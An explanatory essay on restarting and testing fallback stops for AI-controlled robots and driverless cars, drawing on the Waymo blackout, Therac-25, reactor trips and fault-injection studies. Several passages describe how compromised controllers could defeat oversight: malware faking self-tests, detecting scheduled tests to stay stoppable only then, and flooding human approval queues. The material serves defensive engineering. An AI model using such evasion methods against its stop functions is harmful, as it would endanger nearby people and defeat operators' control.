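A compromised machine's self-test is not reliable evidence that it is safe to restart, because malware can falsify the result. Even if a protected component has reinstalled the approved software, the flaw that let the attacker in is probably still there. A reboot also doesn't repair mechanical wear, such as a worn gearbox. People may have moved close to the machine during the stop, as when a technician reaches into a robot cell or a passenger steps out of a car. If a faulty sensor caused the stop, the machine may not detect them.

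During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, Waymo's taxis stood in the streets waiting for answers from remote staff. Two American experts on autonomous vehicles stressed the need for people afterwards. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo's Sam Cooper later said the company had kept the service running so that passengers could reach their destinations.

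Missy Cummings argued in the Reuters analysis carried by Cyprus Mail that remote operations exist so that people can step in when the system does not respond properly. She and Koopman both want extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size. They were discussing whether a company has enough capable people available, not tampered software, but staffing matters for any rule that makes machines wait for a person.

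### The case for automatic recovery

Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, drew the opposite lesson from the blackout. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and blamed regulators for requiring one. He thinks less human interference would make the cars safer. He assumes that the lost connection was the main problem, whereas Waymo blames a backlog of requests. Cars that can act without waiting for an answer would help in either case.

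People may also be scarce or hard to reach. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's roughly 70 remote assistants work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and that one city employee spent 53 minutes on hold. City supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted such delays with the 30 seconds he said the law requires. Waiting for a person was dangerous because the stopped cars were obstructing emergency crews.

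An attacker can also exploit the wait for human approval. If 70 people each need five minutes to approve a restart, they can handle 14 restarts a minute. Anyone who can trigger more than 14 false alarms a minute can make the queue grow without taking control of any machine. Automatic recovery would shorten each stop, but it would also give an attacker with a working exploit another attempt every time the machine restarted.

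Three older practices show how restart by a person works over many years. None involves AI, and all three deal mainly with faults rather than attackers.

### Therac-25: restart as a habit

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits, correspondence and regulators' files.

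The machine had two ways of stopping after an error. A "treatment suspend" required a complete reset. After a "treatment pause", the operator could press P ("proceed") to resume treatment with the same settings. The operator could do this up to five times before the machine forced a suspend.

On 26 July 1985, a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, was having her 24th treatment when the machine paused after five seconds. The display showed the error "H-tilt" and the words "no dose". The operator pressed P to resume treatment, as was standard practice, and the machine paused again in the same way. After the fifth pause it went into suspend, and a hospital technician found nothing wrong. The clinic treated six more patients that day. An AECL technician later estimated that the woman had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, which is 65 to 85 times a typical single dose of about 200 rads.

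The operator had approved every attempt, but the only evidence was the machine's own display, which was wrong. Operators had also learned from experience that pauses were harmless. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, cites an operator involved in another overdose who testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions. Her instructors had told her that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms", and she understood that an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist elsewhere reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 3 hours and 20 minutes on such a day. Some messages were only the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain.

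After the Hamilton accident, Canada's radiation protection bureau told AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend treatment, so that nobody could continue by pressing one key. AECL only cut the number of permitted retries from five to three.

A full reset would have interrupted the habit without revealing the fault. On 21 March 1986, a Therac-25 in Tyler, Texas, gave a patient a radiation overdose. The manufacturer, AECL, said this was impossible and suggested an electrical problem at the hospital. When nobody could find one, the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later it gave another patient an overdose, and the investigation found a software problem only after that. People had taken more than two weeks to decide on the restart, but they had looked for the wrong cause and took not finding it as a reason to continue.

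The earlier Therac-20 had related software faults but injured nobody, because it also had independent hardware interlocks. These physical limits on the beam protected patients better than an operator's approval would have.

### Spacecraft safe mode

A spacecraft that detects a serious fault can put itself into safe mode. It switches off equipment it does not need and turns so that it generates enough power, keeps a stable temperature and can receive commands. It then waits for people on the ground to find the problem and return it to normal work. NASA's Juno, for example, entered safe mode after a fault during its 71st close approach to Jupiter and had resumed normal operations by 10 April 2025 (SatNews, *NASA's Juno back to normal operations after entering safe mode*, 2025).

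Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019), in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, used a database of 240 such events on 21 spacecraft, the oldest launched in 1989. In the curves they fitted to these data, a spacecraft enters safe mode every 245 days on average and takes about 56 hours to recover. It therefore spends about 1% of its time out of service. The simplest of their models gives the probability that an outage lasts longer than *t* hours as

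P(outage > t) = exp[−(t/59)^1.144].

By this formula, 30% of outages end within a day, but nearly 4% last more than a week. Some of the recovery times it is based on are uncertain, because mission records were incomplete or partly subjective.

Besides the repair itself, the outage includes the wait for the next scheduled radio contact, the investigation and the time the command takes to arrive. Pujari and colleagues suggest more frequent contact and better onboard diagnosis, so that the ground team receives more useful data. Both would speed up the decision, which a person would still make.

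Waiting can still delay a mission. A spacecraft with electric engines may have to thrust for weeks or months, and an outage during that time can add more time to the mission than the outage lasted. In simulations of a six-year Mars mission, the total time lost stayed below about 85 days in 99.7% of cases.

Safe mode suits machines that can hold their safe state for days without endangering anyone. A robot arm with locked brakes can often wait that long, but a car in a traffic lane cannot. Safe mode also relies on the spacecraft's own equipment to reach and keep the safe state. On a machine under attack, a component that the attacker cannot alter would have to do this.

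### Reviewing a reactor trip

A reactor trip is a rapid shutdown in which control rods drop into the core. At Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, opening either of two circuit breakers would release the rods. On 22 February 1983, both breakers failed to open on an automatic signal. An operator tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment, so nobody noticed the failure.

Three days later, while the plant was starting up, both breakers failed again, and the operators took about 30 seconds to trip the reactor by hand. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983), plant staff discovered the first failure on 26 February, when they examined the computer printout from 22 February more closely after questions from the commission's inspectors. The evidence had existed before the second start-up, but nobody had examined it closely enough.

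*Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (July 1983), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), asked every reactor operator for programmes to ensure that staff fully understand the cause of an unscheduled shutdown, and how the safety equipment responded, before they restart the plant. According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, plants also had to be able to record and display the data needed for this diagnosis.

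NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1* sets out the commission's guidelines for a good review. Before anyone authorises a restart, the review team should have

- established the root cause and the sequence of events,
- made sure that staff have taken short-term action against the cause,
- checked that the major safety systems responded within their limits, and
- found no new safety concern, such as a cause that occurs much more often than expected.

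The team leader should be a manager at shift-supervisor level or above who holds, or has held, a senior operator's licence. A second reviewer should be a shift technical adviser or an engineer trained to analyse such events. If either of them disagrees with a restart, the plant stays shut down until a review committee has examined the case. The plant must preserve the physical evidence.

These guidelines allow some restarts after an unexplained trip. If the team cannot meet one of the criteria, an independent group assesses the event. This exception is sensible because some faults never recur and leave no trace, but it shifts the assessment to people who did not run the plant during the trip.

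The NRC documents do not measure how many accidents these reviews prevented. The method is also too slow for machines that stop many times a day. Engineers can spend hours on a rare reactor trip, but a Therac-25 operator with 40 malfunctions a day had a minute or two for each. An operator who wants a person's approval to be a meaningful check therefore has to reduce false trips first.

### Eight hundred cars and seventy people

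The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the blackout area. Suppose 800 cars stop at the same moment, 70 people are available to release them, and each release takes five minutes, which is an assumed figure. The staff then need 800/70 ≈ 11.4, or 12 rounds:

12 × 5 minutes = 60 minutes.

The last car moves after an hour and the average car after 31 minutes. Together, the cars stand in traffic for about 415 hours. Releasing all of them within ten minutes would take 400 people, nearly six times as many.

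In the real event, however, the cars stopped at different times over several hours, many continued without help, and the 70 people served Waymo's whole fleet. If only half of those people had been free, the last car in the example would have waited almost two hours. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo declined to tell the city how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, so nobody outside the company can compare the example with the actual delays.

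Now suppose the cars may clear the lane by themselves before they wait. If 90% of them reach the kerb within a minute, 80 remain in traffic. Staff who deal with those first can release them all within ten minutes, and the total time that cars spend blocking lanes falls from 415 hours to about 20. The other 720 cars wait at the kerb for approval to resume their trips, and the last of them still waits an hour.

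The benefit depends on how many cars can reach the kerb. If only half do, clearing the lanes takes half an hour. Space could also be a problem, since 720 cars at 6 m each need 4.3 km of free kerb. After a failed attestation, cars without a trusted backup would have to stay in the lane, and the wait would be an hour again.

### Four separate decisions

The example works because it separates moving out of the way from resuming the trip. Waymo did something similar during the blackout when it had its cars park before recalling them (Smart Cities Dive, 2025).

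After an alarm, operators must decide whether the machine should enter a safe state, whether it should move to a safer place, whether to restore trusted software, and whether to resume the task. Koopman, Cummings and Riggs disagree less when these decisions are considered separately. Riggs's argument is strongest for moving a properly working car out of traffic, but it does not show that a car with altered software should resume carrying passengers.

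The following division is one proposal. It assumes that the machine can tell the four causes apart, which may require outside evidence.

| Cause | Enter a safe state | Move to a safer place | Restore trusted software | Resume the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | Automatic | Automatic if the other sensors suffice | Usually unnecessary | Automatic after an independent check, unless there may have been a collision |
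| Lost network | Automatic | Automatic | Unnecessary | Automatic once the connection and a valid attestation return |
| Failed attestation | Automatic, without the suspect software | Automatic only with a trusted backup | Automatic after saving the evidence | A person approves |
| Confirmed intrusion | Automatic, without the suspect software | Automatic only with a trusted backup | A person directs it | Two people approve |

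#### Sensor fault

If mud covers a camera, the software is usually sound. The machine can move aside using its other sensors and resume work once the camera's data matches an independent sensor's again. The best argument against this is the 2023 Cruise crash, in which a taxi that had misjudged the scene dragged a woman while pulling over.

For this reason, a possible collision should block all further movement until someone has checked, unless staying still is clearly more dangerous than moving. In other cases, automatic recovery is reasonable, but only a limited number of times. If the same fault returns, a technician should examine the machine. Otherwise the software could keep resuming after a fault nobody has investigated, as the Therac-25 operators did by pressing the P key.

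#### Lost network

A healthy car that loses its connection should be able to leave a traffic lane without asking a person first, but it would then be moving while nobody can stop it remotely. An attacker could jam the network to create that situation, or to make many cars pull over in the same street.

Driving slowly for a short distance to a suitable place limits this danger, and a stop button on the vehicle still works without a network. If the car had to stay in its lane, someone could block the road just by jamming the network. When the connection returns, the operator should let the cars resume in groups, once each car has passed a new attestation. If a person had to approve each car, a brief network failure could cause an hour-long queue.

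#### Failed attestation

When a machine's software has the wrong hash and nobody knows why, the hard decision is whether to let it move the machine. Most of these failures may come from unregistered updates. If so, the software could safely drive a car from a motorway lane to the shoulder, and forbidding this would leave the passengers in danger because of what is probably an administrative error.

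Suppose that waiting in the lane carries a 2% chance of a rear-end collision, and that malicious software, if allowed to drive, would certainly cause 50 times as much harm as that collision. Letting the software drive is then the smaller risk only if fewer than one failure in 2,500 is a real attack (0.02/50 = 1/2,500). These figures are invented, and an operator is unlikely to know the true ones. A separate, trusted backup that can drive the car to the shoulder removes the need to choose between these risks.

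A protected component can restore the approved software automatically once it has sent the logs to the verifier. The component should then keep the machine's network ports closed, except for a protected connection to the verifier, because the restored software may still contain the flaw the attacker used.

After the correct software is restored, a person should have to approve the machine's return to work so that someone finds out how the wrong software got onto it. The new hash does not show this, and a person who checks only that the hash is valid adds nothing except delay. If the cause was one unregistered update, a single investigation can cover the whole fleet. One mistaken approval could then release a thousand compromised robots, so the operator should restart a few first and watch them.

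#### Confirmed intrusion

Once investigators know that an attacker got into the machine, they also have to suspect the stored software, the keys and the update server. An automatic restoration could reinstall the attacker's version with a valid signature. People should therefore choose a clean source, fix the flaw that let the attacker in and replace any exposed keys before the machine is restarted.

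Investigating an attack can take days, and the attacker may want a long stop. A warehouse operator may have to accept the loss. A water plant cannot stay shut down that long, so it needs conventional automation or manual control that can run without the AI. If it has neither, the operator may have to run restored machines before anybody fully understands the attack, with the network disconnected and the machines' movements restricted. That is a poor choice, but it may be better than leaving a town without water.

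### What the person must see

The person who approves a restart needs evidence that the suspect controller could not have falsified. The reactor guidelines are a good starting point, although attestation and people near the machine require some additions:

- the reason for the stop in plain language, with the original measurements or logs behind it,
- a fresh attestation result that comes directly from the verifier, and an explanation of any earlier wrong hash,
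- the stop's own performance, including how long it took and whether every brake, valve or contactor worked,
- a current view of the surroundings from a source independent of the failed sensors, and
- the number of similar stops on this machine and across the fleet.

Salem shows why the list should include how the stop performed. The outcome looked normal because the reactor had shut down, but the automatic system had failed and the operator had shut the reactor down instead. Similarly, a robot whose brakes failed may look as if it stopped correctly when it stopped only because it hit a shelf.

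People must also be able to trust the display. During the second Salem failure, the operators neither understood nor believed the indications that the automatic trip had failed. Later tests found that very short signals could produce a trip alarm and a printed record without fully triggering the protection system, so the operators' distrust had some basis. A restart screen should show whether each item is a command, a measurement or an inference, so that nobody takes "brake commanded" to mean "wheel speed zero".

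A remote camera may not show somebody under a vehicle or a hand inside a gripper, so a remote approver may have to guess whether the danger zone is empty. After a collision, or when people could be out of view, the machine should wait for someone on site, even though this makes some stops longer and requires more staff.

The approver also needs enough time and the authority to refuse. Staff who are judged only by how quickly they release machines will approve restarts quickly. Requiring a different person to handle a repeated stop makes it less likely that one person's habit will let the same fault through repeatedly.

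### Who authenticates the person

A restart command can be as dangerous as a stop command. An attacker who steals an operator's password could approve the restart of a machine they have compromised. The controller that failed the check should therefore play no part in verifying the identity of the person who approves the restart.

In one workable arrangement, the operating company decides which employees may approve a restart and gives each a hardware key for signing the approval. The machine's root of trust, or a separate safety controller, keeps the motors disabled until it has verified the signature. The signed approval should name the machine, the software hash and the reason for the stop. It should also contain a new random number from the machine and expire after a few minutes, so that nobody can reuse it after the next stop.

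The approval still proves only that somebody used the right key. The employee may have approved the restart based on false information shown on a compromised office computer. In the Triton attack on a Saudi plant, the attackers worked through an engineering workstation, the kind of computer staff might use for approvals. The employee should therefore view the evidence on a separate device and confirm the machine's identity and software version there before signing.

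After a confirmed intrusion, two people should sign for the restart with separate keys, and at least one of them should be from outside the team under pressure to resume work. Similarly, the reactor guidelines let either reviewer block a quick restart. Requiring two signatures protects against a single stolen key or hasty decision, but not against an attacker who controls the system that issues the keys. The operator therefore needs a way to replace that system's keys from an offline copy.

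Strong authentication can also lock out authorised people, for example if they lose their keys or an earthquake cuts off both approvers. An emergency procedure could let authorised staff on site release the brakes or move the machine slowly by hand, but not resume its task. Firefighters could then push a car out of the way without being able to send it back into traffic.

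## How are fallbacks tested and drilled?

A stop function can be broken for months without anyone noticing, because the machine runs normally until someone needs to stop it. Engineers therefore test it deliberately, starting with the stop circuit, then the whole machine, the people around it and finally the fleet.

### Proof tests of a stop function

A proof test checks, at fixed intervals, for failures the machine does not reveal by itself. For example, a technician opens the verifier's contact in the stop circuit and checks that both contactors open and the motors lose power. The technician repairs any fault, so the next interval begins with a working stop.

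Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that nothing else detects, and *T* the time between tests. The probability that the stop has failed by time *t* after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt while λt is small. It rises steadily from zero to λT, so its average is

PFD = λT/2.

The average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the stop fails when needed. If the failure rate λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour, yearly tests (every 8,760 hours) give a PFD of about 4.4 × 10⁻³, or one failure in about 230 demands. Monthly tests give about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, or one in about 2,700. PFD suits stops that a machine needs at most about once a year. For a light curtain that stops a robot many times a day, engineers use a failure rate per hour instead.

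The formula also assumes that the test finds every failure. A test at standstill does not show whether worn brakes can stop a loaded robot at full speed. If a test finds only a share *c* of the failures, and the rest remain until an overhaul after time *L*, then

PFD = cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2.

With *c* = 90% and an overhaul every ten years, yearly tests give 8.3 × 10⁻³ and monthly tests give 4.7 × 10⁻³. The incomplete monthly test is slightly worse than a complete yearly one, so making a test more complete can help more than running it more often.

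A second contactor helps a great deal if the two fail independently. The average probability that both have failed is then (λT)²/3, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ with complete yearly tests. But both may come from the same faulty batch or sit in the same damp cabinet. If 5% of failures affect both, these shared failures add 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ to the probability, more than eight times the contribution from independent failures.

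#### Why the formula does not cover attackers

The rate λ describes random failures, which occur independently of whether the stop is needed. An attacker can disable the stop first and then make the machine dangerous, so that the stop fails when it is needed. If 30% of the attackers who take over a controller can also disable its stop, the stop would fail in 30% of these attacks. Monthly tests would reduce that figure only if a test happened to fall between the attacker's two steps.

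Malware may also detect a test. If technicians always test on Sunday mornings with the robot in maintenance mode, the malware can leave the stop working then and block it at other times. A single software flaw could disable the stops of a whole fleet, whereas random failures would affect only a few machines.

Operators therefore also need security specialists who start with full control of the main controller and try to disable the stop. These tests produce a list of weaknesses but no failure rate. VicOne, a security vendor, announced a contest for the DEF CON 34 conference in August 2026 in which up to 80 teams would attack simulated robots, but its press release predates the event and contains no results.

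### Fault injection in three settings

In fault injection, testers deliberately cause a fault and observe what the system does. They can do this in a simulation, with real hardware connected to a simulation (hardware in the loop), or on the machine itself.

| Setting | What is real | What testers can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The control software | Responses to thousands of faults, including very dangerous ones | Brake wear, electrical behaviour, exact timing |
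| Hardware in the loop | The controller and its wiring, while a computer calculates the motion | Delays, behaviour during a reset, effects of a cut cable | Slipping wheels, shifting loads |
| Whole machine | Everything except perhaps the people nearby | Actual stopping distance and posture | Rare conditions, because each run is slow and risky |

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend roughly this order in their guidance for industrial plants. They advise operators to begin on equipment built for testing, where simple tests allow quick changes, then move to more realistic systems, including hardware in the loop, before testing the AI further in the working plant. They add that virtual controllers can speed up testing when physical effects do not need modelling. Tests of a stop usually do need to model physical effects. A virtual controller can show that the software closes the feed valve before it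 starts emergency cooling, but not that a sticking valve closes in time.

### Published fault-injection studies

Most published studies inject faults into the AI system and observe its behaviour, so they show more about what a fallback has to handle than about how well it works. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulations of automated vehicles crossing a junction without traffic lights. In 9,661 of them, they falsified the information passed from the perception software to the driving software, using six kinds of error that they call hallucinations.

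Five of the six significantly raised the odds of a collision: missed objects, blind regions, angular drift, phantom objects and delay. The sixth, linear drift, did not, but it significantly reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle, a loss of safety margin that testers would have missed if they had counted only collisions. The result for phantom objects suggests that false alarms are dangerous too, because a vehicle can cause a crash by reacting to something that isn't there. All the runs took place at one kind of junction, so the effects could be much larger or smaller on a motorway.

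The number of failures a test finds also depends on how testers choose the faults. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes FADE, a program that searches for harmful camera and lidar faults in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. FADE found more safety violations than a simplified version of itself in the same scenarios. One injected lidar fault, a line fault, led to an average of 51 violations, compared with about 41 for random noise from an existing benchmark. An attacker would also search for the most harmful fault, so a low failure rate under random faults is weak evidence of security.

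*EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into six simulated robot manipulation tasks and two AI controllers. The eight kinds of fault affected what the robot saw, its instructions, its surroundings, its actions or their timing. Examples include swapping the roles of two objects in an instruction, making one arm release an object before the other was ready, and delaying the commands to one arm.

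In 82 valid runs, the robot completed its task despite a safety violation. Tian and colleagues therefore judge safety separately from task success, using the simulator's record. Fallback tests also need to judge safety separately, because a robot can stop in the right place after hitting somebody on the way.

The EAST study also confirms that each fault took effect before counting the run. Without this check, a run in which the fault never occurred would look like a success. Of 74 possible combinations of task, controller and fault, 63 produced valid evidence. EAST was no better than simpler methods at exposing the robot to dangerous conditions, and its rates were close to those of random but permissible tests. Its main advantage was more systematic coverage.

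How testers count violations can change the result more than the choice of faults. *Alpha* (2026) compared a language model with a scripted controller in directing a simulated robot arm. Safety violations occurred with only one class of fault, in which the arm received an unreachable target. At the highest intensity, the monitor recorded 124 violations for each controller, but these came from only two incidents that lasted hundreds of simulation steps. At low and medium intensity, the language model had one incident and the script had none, which is too small a difference to show that either is safer. The project also audited all 169 attempts from its pilot tests to prevent anyone from omitting bad results unnoticed.

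Some faults are false reports. *BT-Agent* (2026) describes tests in which a robot's skill reports success although the robot has stopped short of its target or not pressed a button far enough. The stop function needs the same kind of test. Testers can make a brake report "closed" while the wheel keeps turning, and check whether the safety controller detects the mismatch.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tests the protection around the AI more directly, by comparing ways of overriding a faulty driving model in the CARLA simulator. Testers record the model's actions on an empty road, then replay them with an obstacle in the way to simulate the model failing to detect it. Every protection system has to handle the same fault, so any difference in outcome comes from the protection.

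*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes faults in a vehicle's orders, such as an order to skip a checkpoint or cross a forbidden area. The faults begin close to where a wrong decision matters most, to test whether the monitor reacts while the vehicle can still recover. The evaluation also counts false rejections, in which the monitor blocks an acceptable order. This matters because a monitor that blocked everything would pass any test that contained only faults.

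### A test for failed attestation

The faults in these studies affect perception, plans and commands. An operator who relies on attestation also has to test what happens when attestation fails. The table lists four failures, with one way to cause each and the response for a machine that can safely slow down and stop.

| Failure | How to cause it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong measurement | Change a few unused bytes of the software, so that the hash changes but the behaviour does not | Start a fallback that does not need the main controller |
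| Expired key | Give the device a test certificate that has run out | Report the expiry, slow down and go to a safe place within the time limit |
| Silent verifier | Block all the verifier's messages | Slow down, then stop in a safe place when the time limit ends |
| Late answer | Hold back a valid answer until the time limit has passed | Ignore the old answer and request a new attestation |

The testers should cause each failure with the machine standing still, moving at full speed with its heaviest load, and in its most awkward position. That position may be one foot in the air for a humanoid, or the middle of a bend for a car. Ten repetitions of four failures in three situations make 120 runs. The testers should also repeat the same movements without any fault, to count false trips.

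In at least half of the runs with a wrong measurement, testers should set the main controller to ignore every stop command and keep sending movement commands. Otherwise, the test shows only that a healthy controller responds to stop commands. For these runs, a humanoid needs a safety harness and a vehicle needs an empty track. The testers must remove their test keys afterwards, since anyone who obtained one could use it to approve altered software.

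They should measure five things:

- **Time to safe state**, from the moment the fault begins until the machine is at rest and can stay there.
- **Distance travelled** in that time. An outside camera should measure it, because the controller's own record may be false.
- **False trips** per hour of operation without faults.
- **Evidence preserved.** A technician who does not know which fault the testers chose should be able to identify it from the logs.
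- **Time to verified restart**, which ends when the machine has a fresh, valid attestation and any approval it needs.

The stopping distance measured in a test depends heavily on when timing starts. Suppose a robot moves at 2 m/s, attests every 10 s and needs 1.4 m to stop after an alarm. If its software changes just after a valid attestation, it can travel 20 m before the next one fails, and 21.4 m in total. Timing the test from the alarm would leave out the first 20 m. The longest distance across test runs is more useful than the average, since people may be standing where only the worst run would reach them.

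The restart also needs a negative test. In some runs, the evidence shown to the approver should contain a serious problem, such as a brake that closed too late. If the approver releases the machine anyway, the approval step does not work, even if the restart was quick.

### What the UN regulations test

Regulators prescribe some of these tests for cars. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h. When the system issues a takeover request, it strengthens the warning after at most 4 s. If the driver does not respond, the car begins its minimal risk manoeuvre no earlier than 10 s after the request, though it may begin at once after a severe failure. During the manoeuvre, the car should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s².

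At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), a car that holds its speed for those 10 s travels 361 m and then needs another 163 m to stop. The whole fallback takes about 19 s and covers 524 m.

The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, conducts or witnesses tests on a closed track. The testers may induce errors to trigger the manoeuvre. They check that it ends only when the driver takes over or the car stops, that the hazard lights come on, and that the driver cannot simply switch the system on again. If the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre, a track test must include one of these lane changes. The authority chooses the exact test conditions, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare a car for one known test.

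Testers check the response to an internal fault by feeding false output signals into the system, as if one unit had failed. The authority must do this for at least one unit, but under the regulation it must not test several simultaneous failures. Single failures are a reasonable model of wear, but an attacker could falsify a sensor and suppress the driver's warning at the same time. The authority spot-checks the manufacturer's analysis of hazards and cyberattacks. The later test on public roads uses a car without faults, so it does not show how the fallback works when the system is damaged.

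The UK Government's *Revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of ALKS against those tests* lists three ways to check the handover to the driver: an audit of the safety documents, a physical check of the controls and warnings, and a demonstration drive. It treats the minimal risk manoeuvre as the last option.

The newer UN Regulation No. 185 has few fixed tests. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a legal summary written before the regulation was adopted, lists safe fallback strategies among the technical requirements. It says validation is expected to include simulation and track tests. According to UN News, test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria.

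Assessors will run confirmatory tests to check the manufacturer's claims. A European Commission proposal of April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, says the choice of test scenarios should depend on the driving feature, where it operates and the scenarios in the safety case. Assessors could run these tests in simulation, but only within what the simulation tools can represent. A June proposal for the parallel global text, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the limits of each set of tools.

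This flexibility lets an assessor choose a test that fits the vehicle, such as the loss of its remote operator on a road without a shoulder. But an assessor who selects scenarios from the manufacturer's safety case may not test failed attestation if the safety case leaves it out. Much will depend on the guidance for interpreting the rules, which was still in development in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026).

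### Exercises with people

A machine can pass all its technical tests and still stay stopped in the road for an hour because nobody knows who is authorised to release it. Organisations find such problems through exercises, which range from tabletop discussions to running a plant without its AI.

In a tabletop exercise, a leader describes an incident step by step, and the participants say what they would do. The leader might announce that forty robots have failed attestation and that the verifier has stopped responding. The exercise may reveal that two managers each thought the other could approve a restart, or that the manufacturer's emergency number is in a file on the failed network. It takes a couple of hours and doesn't require stopping any machines. But it doesn't test whether participants can carry out the actions they describe, such as switching to manual control.

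In a live exercise, staff switch off the AI and run the plant, or one part of it, by hand for a shift. They should begin at a quiet time, with the automatic safety system still active. The exercise keeps their manual skills in practice. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check the AI's outputs against other evidence, such as their own senses, voltage readings or separate temperature and vibration sensors. An exercise leader can test whether staff do this by showing them a plausible but false AI recommendation.

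Manual control may be too slow to serve as a fallback. If one operator has to close eight valves and each takes five minutes, the job takes 40 minutes. In a process that becomes dangerous after 20 minutes, the plant needs a second operator, motorised valves or a different fallback. Staff might not discover this until somebody walks the route.

A 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid provides a real example of manual recovery, although it did not involve AI. That December, attackers remotely opened circuit breakers at three distribution companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff restored power within hours by going to the substations and operating the equipment by hand. This worked because the equipment still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them.

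In exercises with the emergency services, firefighters and police have to practise immobilising a driverless car, opening its doors, releasing its brakes and pushing it aside. They should do this with a car whose network connection is dead, since the remote operator cannot then help. They should also call the company's usual emergency number, because a call to the mobile phone of a manager who is expecting it would not reveal long waits like those in the San Francisco blackout.

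If everyone knows the date and the fault in advance, the drill shows how people perform at their best, but a surprise stop in live traffic would be reckless. A sensible compromise is to announce the time and place but keep the fault secret. The operator should repeat the drill after correcting the problems it revealed, preferably with a different shift.

### What 300 successful drills prove

Suppose an operator drills a fallback 300 times and it works every time. If each drill independently fails with probability *p*, the chance of 300 successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

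p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

As a rule of thumb, the limit is three divided by the number of drills. A single failure in the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%. To support a failure probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, the figure for the stop with monthly proof tests, the operator would need about 8,200 drills without a failure, which would take more than two years at ten a day. Engineers therefore use component data and proof tests to estimate how reliable the parts are, and drills to find the mistakes that those estimates leave out.

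The 1% limit applies only to conditions like those in the drills. If 30 of the 300 drills took place on a wet floor, the failure rate on wet floors could be as high as 9.5%. If none did, the drills provide no direct evidence about wet floors. Repeating the same drill 300 times on one robot provides little evidence about a robot with older brakes, and a software update can make earlier results irrelevant.

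Attackers are a harder case because they choose the conditions. If a stop fails only when a particular message arrives during a restart, thousands of ordinary drills may never trigger the failure, but an attacker who knows about it can trigger it every time.

### Load tests for a whole fleet

A procedure that works for a few vehicles can fail for a whole fleet, as in the San Francisco blackout, because the vehicles share staff, networks and servers.

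Shared resources can fail quite suddenly as load grows. Suppose 70 remote staff each take one minute to answer a car's request, for a total of 70 requests a minute. They can keep up with 63 requests a minute, but at 77 the queue grows by seven a minute. After an hour, 420 cars are waiting, and a new request waits about six minutes. A test at 63 requests a minute would not have revealed this problem, even though an increase of less than a quarter was enough to cause it.

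Attestation can create a similar queue when a network comes back after a failure. If 1,000 robots reconnect at once and the verifier needs half a second for each, the last one waits more than eight minutes. If each robot stops unless it receives an answer within 60 s, only 120 are served in time and the other 880 stop again. They may then all send new requests, which makes the queue longer. A test with ten robots would not reveal the problem, because the verifier would finish in five seconds. Random delays before reconnecting, or additional verifiers, could prevent it.

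Operators can run most of this test without stopping real vehicles. Simulated cars send requests to a copy of the real servers, and real staff work through them while colleagues call the emergency hotline. To find the system's limit, the testers increase the load until something fails. They should repeat the test with some staff missing and one server out of service, because a power cut or an earthquake could cause both.

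Simulated cars don't block a real street or use up capacity on a real mobile phone mast, so the operator also needs a smaller test with real cars. It could stop 30 cars in a depot or on a closed road, disconnect them, and measure how long staff need to clear a lane wide enough for a fire engine. The operator can use the result to help decide how many cars to allow in one district. A recovery test with 200 cars is little evidence that the operator can cope with 800.
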